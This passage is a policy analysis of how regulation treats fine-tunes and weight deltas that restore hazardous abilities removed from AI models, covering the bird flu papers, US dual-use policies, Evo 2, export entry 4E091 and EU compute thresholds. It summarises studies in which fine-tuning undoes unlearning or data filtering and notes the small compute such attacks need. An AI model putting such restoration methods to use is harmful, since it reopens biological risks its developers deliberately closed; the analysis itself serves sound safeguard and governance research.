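An evaluator can publish the scores, the resources the attack required and a general description of the method without publishing the weights, but outsiders then have to trust the results. Casper and colleagues argue that the field needs openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. OpenAI withheld both its fine-tuned models and the details of their training, which makes its findings hard to check. A developer could let a government institute test the fine-tuned model on the developer's own servers. This would provide an independent check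 without creating another copy to guard.

Keeping the fine-tuned weights for a while is useful because better tools may reveal abilities that the first tests missed. The developer should then probably delete them, unless retraining would be very expensive. Deletion achieves little if the training data and code remain easy to steal, since anyone with those files and the public model could repeat the fine-tuning. Repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack would take 34 hours of processor time.

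While a base model is secret, its developer can store the deltas from test fine-tunes separately, so that a thief would need to steal both the base and a delta. This protection ends when the developer publishes the base, because anyone with a copy of a delta made for it can then use that delta, even if it is an old one that staff may have forgotten. Developers should therefore find and review their stored test fine-tunes before they release a model's weights. Watermarking copies of a delta may not help to trace a leak, because Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks often become undetectable after further fine-tuning, merging or compression.

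University researchers have more reason to publish their fine-tunes, because other groups need them to repeat experiments and develop defences. Whether publication is reasonable depends mostly on what a fine-tune adds to what people can already get. Thousands of public models already have their safeguards disabled, so one more fine-tune that strips refusals from a weak public model makes little difference. Researchers should be much more cautious about publishing a fine-tune trained on scarce hazardous data, whether the model works with text or genetic sequences.

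## Dual-use research oversight and biological models

Biologists had to decide whether to publish hazardous results long before AI developers did. They call research dual-use if it has a legitimate purpose but other people could use the results to cause harm. Governments oversee some of this research, mainly by attaching conditions to grants. Most of these rules apply only when someone works with a pathogen in a laboratory, so they don't cover a weight delta for a biological model, even though it is also a research result and its makers can publish it as easily as a paper.

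### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done related work. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

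Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this recommendation. In March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions of both papers.

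The Dutch government could go beyond recommendations because EU regulation 428/2009 requires a licence to export technology that could help someone make biological weapons, and it treated publication in *Science*, an American journal, as an export. The American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, and they saw the export licence as their only tool. It was an awkward tool because, as the European Society for Virology points out in its *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015), nobody knew whether Fouchier could have published in a European journal instead.

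Fouchier saw the demand as censorship. He considered submitting the paper without permission, because applying would set a precedent, but he applied on 24 April 2012, as GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012) reported. Refusing could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology attributes this delay to the licence requirement.

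The legal argument was about basic research, which the regulation exempts and defines roughly as work done mainly to gain new knowledge, without a specific practical aim. Fouchier argued that his study qualified because it investigated how a flu virus adapts to mammals. But this test considers only the scientist's purpose, and a reader with a practical aim could still use the published method to do harm. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, finds the scope of the exemption contentious in both Europe and the United States.

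Erasmus Medical Center took the government to court over the requirement, and a district court ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. The judges held that exceptions to the regulation should be read strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research, as CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported. The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015, on 15 July according to Arms Control Law or 22 June according to UNODA's slides. The appeal judges reasoned that the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. They did not decide whether his paper was basic research.

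A laboratory that fine-tunes a biological model to test its safeguards could make the same argument as Fouchier, and regulators could give the same answer. But the Dutch government knew the author, the manuscript and the journal before publication, whereas someone who uploads a weight delta to a hosting site does not have to notify anyone.

### How the 2024 policy worked

The 2012 papers also prompted American officials to set rules for research on enhanced pathogens. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reviews this history. In May 2024 the United States Government (2024) merged three earlier policies into its *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, which sorted risky experiments into two categories.

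An experiment belonged to Category 1 if it met three conditions:

- It involved a listed agent. The list included every pathogen and toxin that US law already regulates as a "select agent", all pathogens in the highest risk group and most of those in the next one.
- Scientists could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, changing the hosts it can infect, or helping it evade tests, treatments or immunity.
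- The institution or the funder judged that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to health, agriculture or national security.

Category 2 covered experiments likely to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one made more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity. It also covered work with extinct pandemic pathogens, such as the 1918 flu virus. The starting pathogen did not have to be on a list. In both categories, scientists could "reasonably anticipate" an outcome if experts would give it more than a trivial chance, even if they were not confident it would happen.

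Suppose a university team wanted a federal grant to study whether a listed animal virus could adapt to a new host. The lead scientist would identify the risk in the application. If the funding agency favored the proposal on its scientific merits, a review committee at the university would check the experiment's category, weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a plan to reduce the risks. For a Category 1 experiment, the agency would then decide whether the benefits justified the risks. For a Category 2 experiment, a panel of specialists from the agency's parent department would review the case first. One of the panel's criteria was that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The team could not begin the experiment until the agency approved the plan.

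The plan also had to address publication. The implementation guidance (United States Government, 2024) listed options from publishing everything to publishing nothing. In between, a team could withhold particular details, share them only with selected people, or wait until the risk had fallen. These options would suit weight deltas well.

### The replacement in 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful, until a new policy was ready.

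The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces the list of agents with a general definition. If it is unclear whether research falls under that definition, agencies may fund it once an independent review body has examined it. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would cause confusion.

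| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Listed agents, plus any that could become an enhanced pandemic threat | Any harmful biological agent |
| Outcomes | Nine in Category 1, four in Category 2 | Seven |
| Federal funding | Possible after review | Prohibited for dangerous gain-of-function research, possible after review for uncertain cases |
| Purely computational research | Outside the policy, with voluntary review | Not prohibited unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern" |
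| Institutions without federal funding | Voluntary oversight | Voluntary oversight |

The new policy has stronger enforcement. Scientists must attest in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an answer is false, the institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Much of this system was still unfinished at the end of 2026. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects it had paused would stay paused until it set its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance, but NIH does not appear to have published any by early December. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

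### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with several partners in 2025. It predicts the next letter in a genome, much as a language model predicts the next word fragment in a text. Because it learned from genomes across all forms of life, scientists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is harmful or to write new stretches of DNA. Its developers published the weights. They wanted to make it harder to design dangerous viruses with an open model, so they had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants.

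As with filtered language models, there is no removal delta to reverse, so someone who wants the missing ability has to train it into the model.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests how well this protection holds. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on sequences from the excluded kind of virus. They compared how well the model predicted viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence before and after fine-tuning. They also looked for hidden knowledge with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, like those Li and colleagues had used.

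Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the excluded ability, and prediction also improved on sequences not used for training. The probes also found relevant information in the original model. Evo 2 had apparently learned some general biology from the permitted genomes that also applies to the excluded viruses, so the filter removed less than one would expect from the list of missing genomes.

These results suggest that leaving out the genomes gives weak protection against a competent team, at least for the tasks the researchers measured. They don't show that a fine-tuned Evo 2 could design a dangerous virus. A model can predict existing sequences well and still be bad at inventing ones that work, and someone would have to build and test any design in a laboratory.

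The choice of test sequences can also make recovery look broader than it is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the same problem in protein models. It compares each filtered model, as fine-tuning proceeds, with an unfiltered model of the same size, so recovery can be expressed as an amount of compute. Of its 1,461 test sequences from viruses that infect humans, 926 come from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. A model that improved mainly on this family could therefore seem to have regained general knowledge of human viruses. To check for this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning and the test without retroviruses.

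Anyone who runs such tests has to decide what to do with the fine-tuned weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For Evo 2, withholding them would not stop a skilled group from repeating the fine-tuning, because the base model and many viral genomes are already public. For the same reason, other researchers can check the main findings without the weights, so publishing them seems to offer little benefit.

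### Applying the policies to a fine-tune

The 2024 policy would not have covered a researcher at an American university who fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and saved the delta. Its tests concerned research with biological agents, and the US government's implementation guidance excluded *in silico* research, meaning research done entirely on computers.

The guidance recommended that institutions voluntarily review work on computational models that could directly enable someone to design a new biological agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen, whatever the work's source of funding. One example was a tool for predicting genetic changes that would make such a pathogen more virulent or better at escaping immunity. A delta that gave Evo 2 this ability would probably have qualified for review. A delta that only made the model better at predicting viral sequences is a harder case, because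 the step from prediction to design may be large.

The 2026 policy has no equivalent recommendation. Instead, the United States Government promises an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk research from work that involves only technology. Scientists may develop models, and even use them to design new biological agents, without breaching the policy, as long as no "entity of concern" (certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals) takes part. The policy would therefore prohibit a federally funded fine-tune made in a country of concern, even if it was harmless, but allow an American university to make a much more capable one.

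The delta fits more easily into the policies' descriptions of research results. The 2024 definition of dual-use research of concern included information, products and technologies that someone could misuse, and a file of weights could be any of these. But a hazardous file alone did not bring research under Category 1, which also required the research to meet the conditions on agents and outcomes.

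The delta could come under review if the same researcher applied for a grant to build some of the viruses that the fine-tuned model suggests. The 2026 policy applies to plans to create or modify an agent, even when the idea came from a computer. If reviewers thought the work might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher would need a plan for reducing the risk, which could include strict cybersecurity and limits on sharing technology. The university might then have to guard the delta. Another group could publish an identical delta without review if it planned no laboratory work.

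Oversight also depends on funding. Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal life-science money must look for dangerous research in all its projects, including privately funded ones, and report it each year. Companies and institutes without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though those that don't may find it harder to get federal funding later. An individual who fine-tunes a model on rented processors has no institution to review the work.

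The White House order had asked for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding, along with a proposal for any new legislation it required. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need further action by Congress. Other biosafety rules would not fill the gap for model weights. The select agent regulations apply regardless of funding, but they control the possession, use and transfer of actual pathogens and toxins. NIH (2026) has proposed a broader biosafety policy, but it covers laboratory biomedical research at institutions that NIH supports.

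There are good reasons to concentrate on laboratories. A model cannot infect anyone, and biologists use similar tools to study disease and develop vaccines. Reviewing every biological model would also take a lot of time, and the reviewers might not have the right expertise. The 2026 policy requires university committees to have at least five members who know the life sciences. Its list of specialists for the national review body includes cybersecurity experts but not machine learning experts.

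The weakness of this approach is that the person who makes a delta and the person who uses it in a laboratory may be unconnected. An American university could publish the file without review, and someone in a laboratory that no funding agency oversees could download it. Reviewing the university's own experiments would not help at that point.

A modest remedy would be to bring back the 2024 recommendation as a condition of federal grants, limited to models and deltas that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. The condition would not cover companies or individuals without federal funding, but it would cover many of the academic groups most likely to publish such files. Those groups would have to consider the risk before release, while they can still prevent it.

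Governments can also intervene when a design is made into physical DNA. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records, Nextgov reported. Screening could work however the customer got the design, so it doesn't depend on finding every delta. But the government's new screening system has the same funding gap, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to extend it beyond federally funded science.

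### Restricting data instead of weights

Since fine-tuning needs data, governments could control the most sensitive biological data instead of model weights. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats the governance of biological data as a separate task from governing biological AI tools and screening DNA orders. A data rule would have a clear advantage over a rule about weights, because if a developer can't get certain measurements, neither a new base model nor a small adapter it trains can learn from them directly.

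Restricting access to virus genomes would do little about Evo 2, because the genomes excluded from its training data were already available. Laboratories around the world share virus genomes to track outbreaks and to design tests and vaccines. Governments could not recall the existing copies, and restricting new genomes would slow the response to the next outbreak. The probe results also suggest that models can infer some properties of missing viruses from data that nobody would want to restrict.

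New experimental results are a better target for control than genomes or weights, because relatively few laboratories hold them. Scientists can't simply read from a genome sequence how easily a virus spreads or how well it escapes immunity. They have to measure these properties, and data linking them to particular genetic changes is slow and expensive to produce. Some of this data is already in circulation, though. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* uses results from 45 assays to test its models. Vaccine researchers also need similar data to anticipate how viruses will change.

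Existing oversight could handle at least part of this. Experiments that produce the most sensitive measurements usually involve dangerous pathogens, so in federally funded laboratories a committee may already have to review them. The 2024 guidance described how researchers could limit access to sensitive results, and its advice on computational work mentioned datasets and models as well as papers. A committee that already knows the experiment can judge the data much better than a hosting site can judge an unexplained file of weights.

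As with vetted access to hazard modules, the burden would fall on scientists who have trouble getting approval. Custodians could grant access more easily if researchers trained models on a secure computer without downloading the data.

This would still leave open who may take the resulting weights away. A delta trained on restricted measurements could give its holder much of their practical value, and Hu and colleagues' attacks on unlearned models suggest it might also reveal something about the measurements themselves. Access agreements should therefore cover any weights trained on the data. The custodian could test a delta before releasing it from the secure computer, and keep it there if it restored an ability that the public model's developers had deliberately left out.

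## The 2025 US export rule on model weights

Most oversight of dual-use research covers only people who take government money, but export controls apply to everyone, which is why the Dutch government could use them on Fouchier's paper. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended US export controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, licenses exports of goods, software and information with both civilian and military uses.

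The framework dealt mainly with AI chips and did not mention weight deltas. But its drafters defined weights broadly enough to include an adapter, and they had to decide how much further training turns a freely available model into a controlled one. Whether a delta needed a licence depended on which model it belonged to and how that model was trained, and hardly at all on what the delta could do. The government stopped enforcing the framework two days before exporters had to comply.

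### Terms in the export regulations

The bureau's list of controlled items has ten categories, such as computers and telecommunications. Each category has five groups: equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software, and technology. An item's code shows its category and group. In 4E091, the code for model weights, 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, in almost any form, including drawings, tables and electronic files. It defines "software" as programs, which are sequences of instructions. Weights fit neither definition neatly, since they are not instructions and nobody can read them as they would a blueprint. The bureau put them in the technology group, so showing them to a foreigner can count as a kind of export.

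The word "required" narrows the controls on technology to the part that is "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled feature. In the bureau's example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Manufacturing techniques A, B and C can produce a 399 MHz version. Adding D and E raises the speed to 400 MHz, so only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer needs all five.

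A restoration delta resembles D and E because it is responsible for the difference between a public model that lacks a dangerous ability and the complete model that has it. But entry 4E091 does not use the word "required". A general note to the list, which the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page reproduces, controls technology required for listed items "according to the provisions in each Category". For computers, those provisions cover technology for listed equipment and software but not for listed weights, so they would not control a delta that 4E091 does not cover.

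The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, generally excludes "published" technology. Technology is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Meta's first LLaMA release would probably not have qualified, because Meta approved each user and limited what they could share.

A "deemed export" is a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Letting a visitor inspect a file can count as a release. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons for this purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) revised many of these definitions long before it applied them to AI.

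### What entry 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It defined parameters as "any value learned during training". It set no minimum number of parameters and did not require a file to contain a working model. The operation count included pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning. In its worked example, the bureau calculated this count with the usual formula for training compute.

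The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Other companies can often copy a model's design, but training the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. The bureau acknowledged that compute was only a proxy for performance and was open to better measures.

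A separate note applied if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data that a single other AI model had generated. The developer then had to add to the model's total the operations used to generate the data and, if the generating model was closed, the operations used to train it. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²³ operations, mostly on unpublished outputs from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's total becomes at least 2.001 × 10²⁶, so its weights are controlled.

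This would apply to distilled students like those of Lee and colleagues. A developer who used their method to distill a closed model without its hazardous knowledge could still need a licence to send the student abroad. The note makes sense as a way to stop companies from exporting a powerful model's general abilities in a smaller model, but it doesn't distinguish a safer student from a more dangerous one.

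The rule required exporters to get a licence for every country. The bureau would presume approval for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, and refusal for all other countries. An exception let companies from the United States and those allies receive weights without an individual licence. These companies could also store weights in most other countries if their facilities met security conditions. Their employees were exempt from the deemed-export requirement, so a Chinese citizen working for an American laboratory could use its weights, but a visiting researcher employed by a Brazilian university would have needed a licence.

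The drafters wrote one of the security conditions with whole models in mind. If a connection at a foreign data centre is fast enough for someone to extract the model's weights within six months, the operator must restrict it to a narrow, well-secured interface. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the framework in a database of AI laws and policies, includes the guidelines that set this condition.

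Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 was one ten-thousandth the size of the full fine-tuned model, so a connection that would take six months to leak the full model would leak the adapter in about 26 minutes. An operator who wanted to protect a restoration delta would need to set limits based on the delta's size.

The entry had two main exemptions. The first covered published weights, however much training they had received. The second covered closed models trained with less compute than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. Officials would compare capability using a combination of widely used benchmarks. As better open-weight models appeared, more closed models would become exempt.

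The bureau argued that nobody has much reason to steal a closed model if a better one is free. At the time, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it thought the benefits of open models, including outside safety research, outweighed the risks for the time being. The argument about theft is reasonable for general ability, but it is weaker for a closed model that is exceptionally good at virology and mediocre on ordinary benchmarks, because a public model with better benchmark scores might not be a substitute.

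### Fine-tunes of public models

Models derived from published ones were also exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a second figure, whichever was higher. This limit stopped a company from adding an enormous amount of private training to a public model and treating the result as if it were still public.

Both numbers were drafted carelessly. The bureau's introduction to the framework gives the first as 2 × 10²⁵. The second is 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", but the entry has two notes labelled Note 2. One defines the operations as all those used to train a model, which would make the limit a quarter of that total. The other describes the compute needed to match the best published model.

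A quarter of the total seems the more natural reading. The data-centre guidelines use a similar measure, allowing operators to fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. A quarter of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵, which suggests that the number in the entry is the intended one and the introduction is mistaken. On this reading, a published model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations could be trained with about 10²⁶ more before the exemption ended.

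Neither ambiguity matters for an ordinary fine-tune. The table compares the lower limit with some of the training runs already described.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the largest GRAM model | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1/8,000,000 |
| Worked fine-tune of a model with 70 billion weights | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/6,000,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* attack with biology text | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1/2,000,000 |
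| UNDO on a model with 70 billion weights | 3.8–5.0 × 10²⁴ | 15–20% |

Reaching the limit by fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model would take about 60 trillion tokens, four times as many as its original training used in the example, and 14 million hours of H100 time. Even then, the model's total training compute would be only about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, below the 10²⁶ threshold at which the entry applied.

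The note on generated data also leaves unclear which training the 10% is measured against. If a researcher fine-tunes a public model entirely on private outputs from a controlled one, the fine-tune is far below 10% of all the training the public model has received, so the controlled model's training would not count. But if only the added training is considered, the share is 100%, and the researcher would immediately exceed the limit. The definition of operations favours the first reading because it includes pre-training.

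The limit therefore did not restrict fine-tuning that restores a hazardous capability. O'Brien and colleagues needed only one two-millionth of the limit to fine-tune a model on text about biological threats. The EU and California also set compute thresholds for modified models, and any threshold designed to catch large training runs will have the same difficulty catching small, specialised ones.

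### Three files under the 2025 text

The bureau doesn't appear to have ruled on adapters or hazard modules, so the answers here are interpretations of the rule's text.

An adapter for a public model would almost certainly have been exempt. If the public model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, neither it nor the adapter met the entry's basic condition. If it was trained with more, the adapted model was still exempt because it was derived from published weights and an ordinary adapter adds too little training to change that. The adapter's training data made no difference, even if it included the documents that O'Brien and colleagues withheld. Keeping the adapter private made no difference either, because the exemption depended on the base model being public.

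Other parts of the regulations might apply to a private adapter. One set of rules restricts exports by people who know that the recipient will use an item for biological weapons. The control list also includes microorganisms and toxins, and the general note covers technology required to produce listed items. If an adapter contained unpublished information required to produce a listed toxin, the bureau could argue that the file was controlled technology, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The bureau would have to show that weights count as information even though people can't read them, and probably also that the model could reliably output the information in the adapter.

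An adapter for a closed, controlled model was probably covered. Training produces the adapter's values, so they are parameters under the entry's definition, and they are for a model whose training exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The entry counted operations for the whole model, including any fine-tuning, so the small amount of compute used to train the adapter seems unlikely to exempt it, though an exporter could object that an adapter is not a model. On this reading, a file with only the 13 trained numbers that Morris and colleagues used could have needed a licence.

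The definition fits a full weight delta less neatly, because a delta consists of differences between learned values. Officials would have had good reason to ignore this distinction, since adding the delta to the base model's weights produces learned weights. A better entry would have explicitly mentioned differences between weights.

This interpretation would also have covered many harmless files. An adapter that teaches a closed model a bank's house style is a set of parameters, just like one that restores knowledge of virology. Sending it to a bank in Brazil would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial, even though the file is useless without the model. Most companies could have avoided the problem by keeping the adapter on the developer's servers and letting customers use the model there, which the framework did not restrict.

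The hazard module is the hardest of the three. Suppose a developer trains a model with GRAM, using more than 10²⁶ operations, then publishes the core but withholds the virology module. The module's values are unpublished parameters from a controlled training run, so the exemption for published parameters should cover the core but not the module.

The developer might reply that the complete model is derived from a published one, because the core is public and the module adds little training. But GRAM trains the core and the module together, and the developer makes the public version by removing the module, which counts against this argument. The same objection applies when a developer publishes an unlearned version of a model and keeps the original, because the public model again came from the private one.

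If the developer instead published the core first and later trained a virology adapter for it, the adapted model would be derived from a published one and therefore exempt. The two files could give a user the same ability, so a developer could have avoided the licence by changing the order of its work, without making anyone safer.

The module could also have fallen under the exemption for models no better than the best published one. Adding virology knowledge barely changes a model's average score on general benchmarks. If another developer had published a stronger model that required more compute, the entry would not have covered the complete GRAM model or the module.

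Because of the exemption for publication, the developer could have published a controlled module for everyone in the world without a licence, but would have needed one to send it securely to a single vetted laboratory in Brazil, and the bureau would normally have refused. The data-centre guidelines state that they do not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The Dutch government took the opposite approach with Fouchier's paper, treating publication as the export.

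The bureau was following its general practice of leaving published information alone, not approving the publication of hazardous weights, and it reserved the option to act if open-weight models became more dangerous. But publication is the most damaging way to release a restoration delta. Export control of this kind can help keep a secret file from particular countries only while its owner also wants to keep it secret.

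### Non-enforcement and the rule's present status

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that on 13 May the Department of Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the framework. Jeffery Kessler, the head of the bureau, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the framework, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

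A press release does not repeal a regulation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the bureau had not specifically addressed the controls on model weights. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO to determine whether the press release was legally a rule. According to Pillsbury, companies have to make their own compliance decisions based on the risk.

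The bureau began a formal repeal by sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a simpler replacement, so it was unclear whether the entry on weights would remain.

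The regulations' definition of "model weights" still referred to 4E091 on 11 August 2026. The bureau does not appear to have published a rule removing the entry since then, so 4E091 is probably still part of the regulations, although nobody enforces it. Kessler's instruction offers some reassurance to a company planning to send controlled weights abroad, but a later official could reverse it without writing a new rule. The argument over licensing weights resumed in June 2026 with a government directive.

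### An older control on keys that unlock encryption

The same regulations contain a much closer parallel to a restoration delta. Entry 5A002.a controls many products that use strong encryption to keep data confidential. For common methods that use one secret key to encrypt and decrypt data, "strong" means a key longer than 56 bits. The entry excludes some ordinary products, such as equipment made only for banking, and many exporters of the products it does cover can use a licence exception.

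Manufacturers often build encryption into a device but leave it switched off until the customer pays for it or gets approval. For example, to turn on the encryption in a network router, the customer may need a licence key that the company has generated for that router's serial number. The regulations call this "cryptographic activation". The mechanism must come from the manufacturer and be tied either to a single device or to one customer's devices.

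The router without its key is not controlled under 5A002.a, because the customer can't use the encryption. The key is controlled under 5A002.b, which covers any "cryptographic activation token". Such a token either converts an uncontrolled product into a controlled one or unlocks additional encryption in a product that is already controlled. Entries 5D002.b and 5E002.b cover tokens in the form of software or technology, so the manufacturer cannot avoid the control by emailing the key instead of shipping a physical device.

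The key may be a short string of characters that contains no encryption. The bureau controls it because of what it does to another product. If the rule covered only working encryption products, an exporter could ship the router and the key separately without needing approval for either.

How the router is treated depends on how secure its lock is. Entry 5A002.a covers encryption that is usable, has already been activated, or can be activated "by any means other than secure" cryptographic activation. *Cryptographic Activation*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirms that a product remains controlled if its activation mechanism is not secure. If the customer could turn on the router's encryption from a settings menu, or with a password that works on every router, the router would count as an encryption product from the start.

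Without this condition, manufacturers could avoid the control by shipping every product with its encryption nominally switched off. The entry also requires exporters to make product details available on request, so that officials can establish whether the encryption is usable without activation.

### Where the comparison with deltas holds

A public model with a hazardous capability removed is like the locked router, and the restoration delta is like the key. The delta may be small and useless on its own, but it converts a model that anyone may have into one that its developer chose not to release. A module that adds virology to a closed model that is already controlled matches the second part of the token definition.

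The condition about secure activation is at least as useful. Applied to AI, it would let a developer treat a capability as absent only if an outsider could not restore it without the developer's file. It would not be enough that the public model normally fails to show the capability.

Existing results suggest that many models would fail. Fine-tuning on ordinary text undid most of RMU's effect on the Qwen3.5 model that Jin and colleagues tested. By the logic of 5A002.a, that public model should count as still having most of the capability, and controlling the delta would do little because people could restore most of the capability without it. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would do better, since training on ordinary text did not restore their biology knowledge, though training on the right documents might restore some of it.

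The analogy fails most seriously on secrecy. A licence key works because nobody can guess it. If the router accepts only one 128-bit key, there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An H100 at the speed assumed earlier would need about 20 quadrillion years to try them all, even if each guess took a single operation. The same processor could supply the compute for the worked fine-tune in two hours and twenty minutes. Many different deltas could restore the same capability, and anyone with suitable data and a little compute can look for one. A delta is closer to a real key if it was trained on scarce measurements that an outsider might need years to collect.

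Deltas are also harder to contain than licence keys. A leaked router key affects only one device or customer, while a leaked delta for a public model works on every copy of that model. The developer could encrypt the delta separately for each customer, but encryption protects it only until the first customer decrypts it. The regulations already use the term "access information" for the passwords and decryption keys that open encrypted technology.

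The router already contains its encryption, and the key only permits its use. A delta that reverses shallow unlearning is similar, because most of the knowledge is still in the public weights. But if the developer filtered the training data or stored the knowledge in a module, the delta may carry the knowledge itself, and sending it abroad is closer to shipping the encryption chip than the key.

A rule modelled on 5A002.b would also need to define the product that the delta unlocks. For encryption, officials can look up the method and key length. The 2025 framework's only comparable measure was training compute, which a restoration delta hardly changes, and the framework exempted small modifications of public models. Even if the list had included an entry like 5A002.b for deltas, a public model with its dangerous capability restored would still have counted as an uncontrolled product. The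 bureau would first have had to decide which capabilities to control and how to test for them.

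## EU and California thresholds for modified models

The US export rule applied when someone sent weights abroad. The European Union and California have mainly regulated the companies that develop models, so they had to decide who is responsible for a model after someone else changes it. Both set a threshold based on training compute, but a fine-tune that restores a hazardous capability can use thousands or millions of times less compute than that threshold.

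### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. This is the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. Under the Act, one model can be fine-tuned into another, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever does the fine-tuning becomes a provider.

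The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

In the usual formula for training compute, 6 × weights (P) × tokens (D), an ordinary fine-tune leaves P unchanged, so P cancels out:

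6 × P × D_new > ⅓ × 6 × P × D_original, which means D_new > ⅓ × D_original

A modifier therefore becomes a provider after training the model on about a third as much data as its developer did. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold is about 5 trillion, whereas the fine-tune in that example used 10 million.

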